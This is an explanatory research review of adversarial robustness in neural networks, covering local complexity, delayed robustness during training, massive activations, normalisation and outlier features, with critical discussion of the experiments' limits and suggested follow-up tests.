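In the toy network, the data point 2.9 with r = 0.2 has test points at 2.7 and 3.1. These lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 3, so the local complexity is 1 at 2.9, compared with 0 at the data point 2.

Low local complexity doesn't guarantee robustness. The two-pixel "cat" classifier from the PGD example has no switching boundaries, but the attack still changed its answer. Robustness also depends on how steep the function is and how close the data point lies to the decision boundary, where the answer changes.

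A network can also cross many switching boundaries with little effect on its output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts' hidden states after the first layer of a language model and gradually changed one into the other. For two dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant except for one jump partway through. Meanwhile, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone switched on or off.

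Theory gives some support for a connection on average. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) relates the density of linear regions to the network's total variation, which measures how much its output changes across the input space. But an attacker looks for the worst change near one input, which can be large even when the average change is small.

### Robustness that arrives late

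Humayun and colleagues used local complexity to explain why networks can become resistant to attack late in training. They trained networks without adversarial examples, continued long after test accuracy had levelled off, and attacked the networks with PGD throughout. Accuracy under attack was low at first but began to climb much later, which they call delayed robustness. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 started to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

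Local complexity usually fell at the start of training, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the data points and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this "region migration". In one network trained on handwritten digits, they counted the linear regions in four areas of equal size. The two near the decision boundary had about 88,000 and 123,000, while the two farther away had about 32,000 and 33,000. The second fall always began before the delayed robustness appeared, but nobody knows why it happens so late.

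Most of these tests used only ten steps of PGD. Very long training can produce very large output scores, which may mask the gradient that PGD uses. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in one setting, so masking is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Batch normalisation is a bigger limitation. It rescales each neuron's input using the input's average and spread over a batch of data, and it is standard in networks such as ResNet18. When Humayun and colleagues added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. They explain that batch normalisation places the switching boundaries as close to the training data as possible. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore left it out of their ResNet18. They kept LayerNorm in their transformers, where it did not prevent delayed robustness.

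### How one large value can keep boundaries away

Fahradyan and colleagues prove their main theoretical result for a network of ReLU layers with residual connections. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches at the points z where w · z + b = 0. The distance from a hidden state x to this boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose one entry of the hidden state, x_k, is much larger than the others. Write x_rest and w_rest for the two vectors without entry k. The proof needs two assumptions, where η is a number between 0 and 1:

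- ‖x_rest‖ < η |x_k|, so the large entry dominates the hidden state
- |w_k| > η ‖w_rest‖, so the neuron gives the large entry enough weight

The product w · x consists of w_k x_k and the contribution of all other entries. At worst, that contribution and the bias both work against the large term, so

|w · x + b| ≥ |w_k| |x_k| − |w_rest · x_rest| − |b|

The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. By the first assumption, |w_rest · x_rest| is therefore at most η ‖w_rest‖ |x_k|, which gives

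distance ≥ ( |x_k| (|w_k| − η ‖w_rest‖) − |b| ) / ‖w‖

The second assumption makes the inner bracket positive, so the distance grows with the large entry. It exceeds any chosen δ whenever

|x_k| > (δ ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η ‖w_rest‖)

For example, take w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 1 and η = 0.1, with the first entry as the large one. The length of w is 1, so a distance of 10 requires a value above (10 + 1) / (0.6 − 0.08), or about 21. The hidden state (−22, 2) is 10.6 away from the boundary, while (−2, 0.1) is only 0.12 away.

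The second assumption has to hold for every neuron in the layer. It fails for a neuron with w = (0.05, 1) and b = 0, and the hidden state (1000, −50) lies on that neuron's boundary despite its huge first entry. A layer with thousands of neurons probably has some that give the large entry very little weight, and the proof doesn't cover such a layer.

### Why the guarantee fails in deep networks

A small change to the input can grow as it passes through the network. Let α be the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. A residual layer adds its output to its input, so it can enlarge a change by a factor of up to 1 + α. By the time a change of size δ reaches layer ℓ, it may have grown to (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ. The condition for the whole network is therefore

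x_k > ( (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ ‖w‖ + |b| ) / ( |w_k| − η ‖w_rest‖ )

for every neuron in every layer. Here x_k is the large entry before the first layer, and it must be positive. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so later layers can't reduce it.

With α = 1 and the neuron from the example in every layer, a distance of 10 requires these values:

| Layers | Value required |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 21 |
| 5 | about 310 |
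| 10 | about 9,800 |
| 20 | about 10 million |

A smaller distance requires a smaller activation, but each extra layer still roughly doubles the activation needed. With 20 layers, a massive activation of 3,000 guarantees a distance of only about 0.003.

Even this is optimistic, because α = 1 is too low for a wide layer that satisfies the assumptions. If 200 neurons all have a weight of 0.6 on the same entry, their weight matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of at least 0.6 × √200, or about 8.5. Five layers then require a value of about 156,000 instead of 310, so the guarantee is useless for deep networks. Massive activations might still protect these networks, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer, but showing that would take experiments.

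### Large values and robustness develop together

Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations, local complexity and accuracy under AutoAttack during the training of several networks. The table gives the attack limit ε for each network. An MLP has only feed-forward layers, MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and The Pile is the text collection used to train the Pythia models.

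| Network | Training data | What the attacker changes | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual MLP | MNIST | pixels | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.0025 |
| ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small | Imagenette | pixels | 0.0025 |
| Small GPT | Shakespeare's works | token vectors | 0.01 |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile | token vectors | 0.001 |

In all six, the large values grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. The same happened in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though their robustness began to rise earlier in training than that of the smaller networks. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training set was much larger, which fits Humayun's finding that more training data makes delayed robustness appear earlier.

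Most of the attacks on images were very weak. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.0025 is about 0.6 of a colour level, less than a twelfth of the usual limit of 8/255. AutoAttack was also cut to 10 steps for each gradient-based attack and 2,000 queries for Square Attack, from 100 and 5,000 in Croce and Hein's standard version. Fahradyan and colleagues did not use Square Attack on the language models, so those tests had no gradient-free check for masking.

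Under attacks at the usual limit, DINOv2 models lose almost all their accuracy whether or not they have massive activations, so any protection is hard to see.

Many properties of a network change during training, so two of them rising together is weak evidence that one affects the other. Accuracy under attack also tends to rise as a model learns to answer correctly, because it counts only correct answers.

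Findings on weight decay offer some indirect support. McClendon and colleagues found that it limits the largest activations, and Humayun and colleagues report that strong weight decay delays or removes region migration. We would expect this if region migration depends on large values. But weight decay shrinks every weight in the network, so it could affect the largest activations and region migration separately.

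### Removing the large values

To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and attacked the altered models. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack leaves unchanged.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy, no attack | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
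| ViT Tiny | top 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

The small GPT gives the clearest result. Without its four largest activations, almost none of its predictions survived the attack, and local complexity was 3.7 times as high. In the other two models, local complexity rose by about 30%.

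Fahradyan and colleagues also examined the last layer of a residual MLP trained on MNIST. When they zeroed the largest activation entering that layer, the number of linear regions in a two-dimensional slice around three data points rose from 3,083 to 4,558. The number rose less when they reduced the activation by a third or two thirds.

In these experiments, removing the large values makes the networks more sensitive. This doesn't establish that the values normally protect the networks, because removing them also badly damages the model. A damaged model may make less confident predictions, which are easier for an attacker to flip. Zeroing random activations doesn't control for this, since it hardly reduces accuracy. A better control would damage the GPT in another way until its accuracy also fell to about 26%, and then compare consistency.

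Pythia 160M is fragile even with its massive activations intact. The attack changed more than 93% of its predictions while altering each entry of the token vectors by at most 0.001. Any protection that massive activations give this model is therefore small.

### Are these really massive activations?

The large values in these experiments differ from what Mingjie Sun and colleagues named massive activations, which appear at very few tokens and hardly depend on the input. Every token has large values in Fahradyan's small GPT and in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models examined. A feature dimension that is large at every token is closer to an outlier feature.

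Some of the large activations also depend on the class of the input. In the residual MLP, they appear at the same positions for images of the same digit and at different positions for different digits. They carry information about the class, so they can't be constant biases. Clamping them to an average over all digits would probably reduce accuracy, whereas clamping massive activations in Llama 2 did no harm.

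*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports a different result for Pythia, in which the first token and the full stop had much larger norms than other tokens after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps. The two findings are compatible if ordinary tokens have a few entries that are large compared with their other entries, and the first token's largest entries are much larger still. Fahradyan and colleagues average the largest values over all tokens, so a few extreme tokens can account for much of the rise in their curves.

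Under the theory, a large value can move only its own token away from a boundary, because a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Fahradyan and colleagues use this to explain their observations. ViT Small has its large values in the class token, which it uses to make its prediction, while a language model needs them at every token because it makes a prediction from each one.

By the same reasoning, massive activations at the first token of Llama 2 could protect predictions made from later tokens only indirectly, through attention. Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that not every token in Llama 2 has large values, and suggest testing whether such models develop delayed robustness.

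### Does the attack get weaker during training?

In the language models, the attacker changes the token vectors that enter the first layer. Fahradyan and colleagues kept ε and the radius used for local complexity fixed throughout training. If the token vectors grow, the same ε becomes a smaller relative change, and the model may seem more robust only because the attack has weakened.

Transformer parameters do tend to grow during training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and found that the length of its parameter vector grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps. But growth was generally slower in earlier layers, and the result is not specific to the token vectors.

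Chung, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability*, come closer to the question. The entries of a token vector average almost zero, so its length is approximately

‖e‖ ≈ √d · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. In a 48-layer GPT-2 with d = 384, the average σ after training was 0.0892, which corresponds to a length of about 1.75. If training started from GPT-2's usual σ of 0.02, the length grew from about 0.39, or roughly 4.5 times. An ε of 0.001 would then fall from 5% of a typical entry to 1.1%.

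Growth of this kind could account for part of the apparent gain in robustness. We don't know how much, because Fahradyan and colleagues don't report the lengths of their token vectors, and Pythia's may have grown less than GPT-2's. The checkpoints are public, so someone could measure the lengths and repeat the attacks with ε set to a fixed fraction of a typical entry. Comparisons between model sizes need the same correction, since Chung and colleagues found that larger models in several families, including Pythia, have smaller token-vector entries.

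Local complexity has a similar problem because larger inputs alone can lower it, without any learning. Humayun and colleagues measured it in an untrained network with random weights, at points farther and farther from the origin, and it fell with distance at every setting they tried.

This objection doesn't apply to the image models, because pixel values stay in the same range throughout training. It also can't explain the zeroing results, because those comparisons use the same model, token vectors and ε.

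### A possible role for normalisation

The theory leaves out attention and normalisation, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge. Omitting normalisation is a serious limitation for transformers, because RMSNorm fixes the length of each block's input at √d, which is 64 when d = 4,096. A massive activation can't move the block's input farther from the origin than that, however large it becomes, so the distance to a switching boundary can't keep growing as it does in the proof.

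Normalisation might protect a token in another way. The following is a rough calculation, not a published result. Suppose an attack changes a hidden state h by a small vector u at right angles to h. The length of h hardly changes, so

RMSNorm(h + u) ≈ RMSNorm(h) + (√d / ‖h‖) · u

With d = 4,096, a sideways change of length 1 has these effects:

| Length of the hidden state | Length of the change after normalisation |
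|---|---|
| 20, an ordinary token | 64 / 20 = 3.2 |
| 3,000, a token with a massive activation | 64 / 3,000 ≈ 0.02 |

The next block therefore sees a change 150 times smaller at the token with the massive activation.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) supports the general idea that outliers work through normalisation, by rescaling the other values in a vector. It doesn't apply the idea to attacks.

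There are three reasons to doubt that massive activations give much protection. First, normalisation shrinks the token's useful content by the same factor as the attacker's change, so a later layer that amplifies the content also amplifies the change. Second, in models like Llama 2, only a few tokens benefit. Third, the change stays in the running sum, so it regains its relative size when late blocks remove the massive activation.

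The effect could still keep the attention sink steady. The first token carries little content that later tokens need, so shrinking its other activations relative to the massive ones loses little useful information. The token's key and value would then stay nearly constant under attack, as long as the attack doesn't reduce the massive activations themselves. Researchers could test this by measuring how far an attack moves each token's normalised hidden state and comparing tokens with and without massive activations.

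### Outlier features and unfamiliar photographs

Large values also accompany robustness to natural distribution shifts, which are changes in the kind of image rather than attacks. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested this robustness in image models trained with different data. The tests used five variants of ImageNet, including one of sketches and one of objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places.

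CLIP models trained on large collections of captioned images handled these shifts well. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 68% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 60% across the five variants. A model of the same design trained only on ImageNet reached 80% on ImageNet and averaged 41% across the variants.

To look for outlier features, Crabbé and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of each image's final feature vector:

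kurtosis = average over entries of ( (entry − mean) / standard deviation )⁴

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme entries because it raises each entry's deviation from the mean to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a much higher value indicates outliers. Many of the robust models had a kurtosis far above 3, while the non-robust ones stayed close to it. The same was true of robust ResNets, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers.

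Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced both outliers and robustness. The next table shows this for CoCa, another family of models trained on images and captions. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the five variants exceeds what we would expect from its ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points.

| CoCa model | Kurtosis | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original | 12.0 | 24 |
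| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 3.6 | 14 |
| ViT-L/14, original | 15.5 | 34 |
| ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 21 |

The fine-tuned models lost most of their outliers but kept more than half of their effective robustness, so outliers can't be its only source. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, varied training data produces both. In that case, outlier features would be a sign of robustness, not its cause. Fahradyan and colleagues found that a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 also developed large values, which complicates this explanation a little. But the two teams measured different things, since Crabbé and colleagues looked only at the final features, where massive activations have often already disappeared.

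Robustness to unfamiliar photographs also doesn't imply resistance to attack. CLIP models are among the most robust to natural distribution shifts, but the feature-space attack described earlier reduced one model's accuracy to almost zero.

Register tokens may also help with natural shifts. In the largest DINOv2 model that has registers, these tokens hold the massive activations. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports better accuracy on unfamiliar images when a classifier uses the registers alongside the usual features. A classifier that used only the registers did worse. The experiments did not include gradient-based attacks.

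### Models trained without massive activations

If massive activations protect a network, a network that never develops them should be easier to attack. Attacking such a network would be a better test than zeroing massive activations, because the network works normally without large values. No one appears to have published this test.

The closest available experiment concerns differential attention, a design that computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

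output = (A₁ − λA₂) V

Differential attention uses a subtraction meant to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens, and its inventors reported that it also reduces outlying activations in language models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) compared it with standard attention in small vision transformers and in CLIP. Attacks generally succeeded at least as often against differential attention as against standard attention. The gap was widest on datasets with few classes and narrower on ImageNet.

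At first sight this fits the protection hypothesis, but Takahashi and colleagues offer a more direct explanation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two sets of weights with respect to the input, and θ the angle between them. The sensitivity of the difference is

‖g₁ − λg₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ cos θ

With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the difference is 0.2 times as sensitive as A₁ alone if the gradients point the same way, and 1.8 times as sensitive if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues found that opposing gradients were common in trained models. The subtraction can therefore explain the fragility without massive activations, which they did not measure.

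In the small vision transformers, which had between one and 12 attention layers, adding more layers of differential attention made the model more robust to small changes, but this advantage faded when the attacker could make larger changes. A fair test of massive activations would therefore have to compare models of the same depth at several attack strengths.

Language models suitable for testing this already exist. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* compares three designs whose largest outliers are about 6,000 with standard attention, 2,800 with gated attention, and 150 with gating and two further changes. Their training losses are similar (1.964, 1.957 and 1.952). Shangwen Sun's 7-billion-parameter models offer a similar range of outlier sizes. If massive activations protect a model, the versions with the smallest ones should lose more accuracy under the same attack, with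 ε scaled to the size of each model's token vectors.
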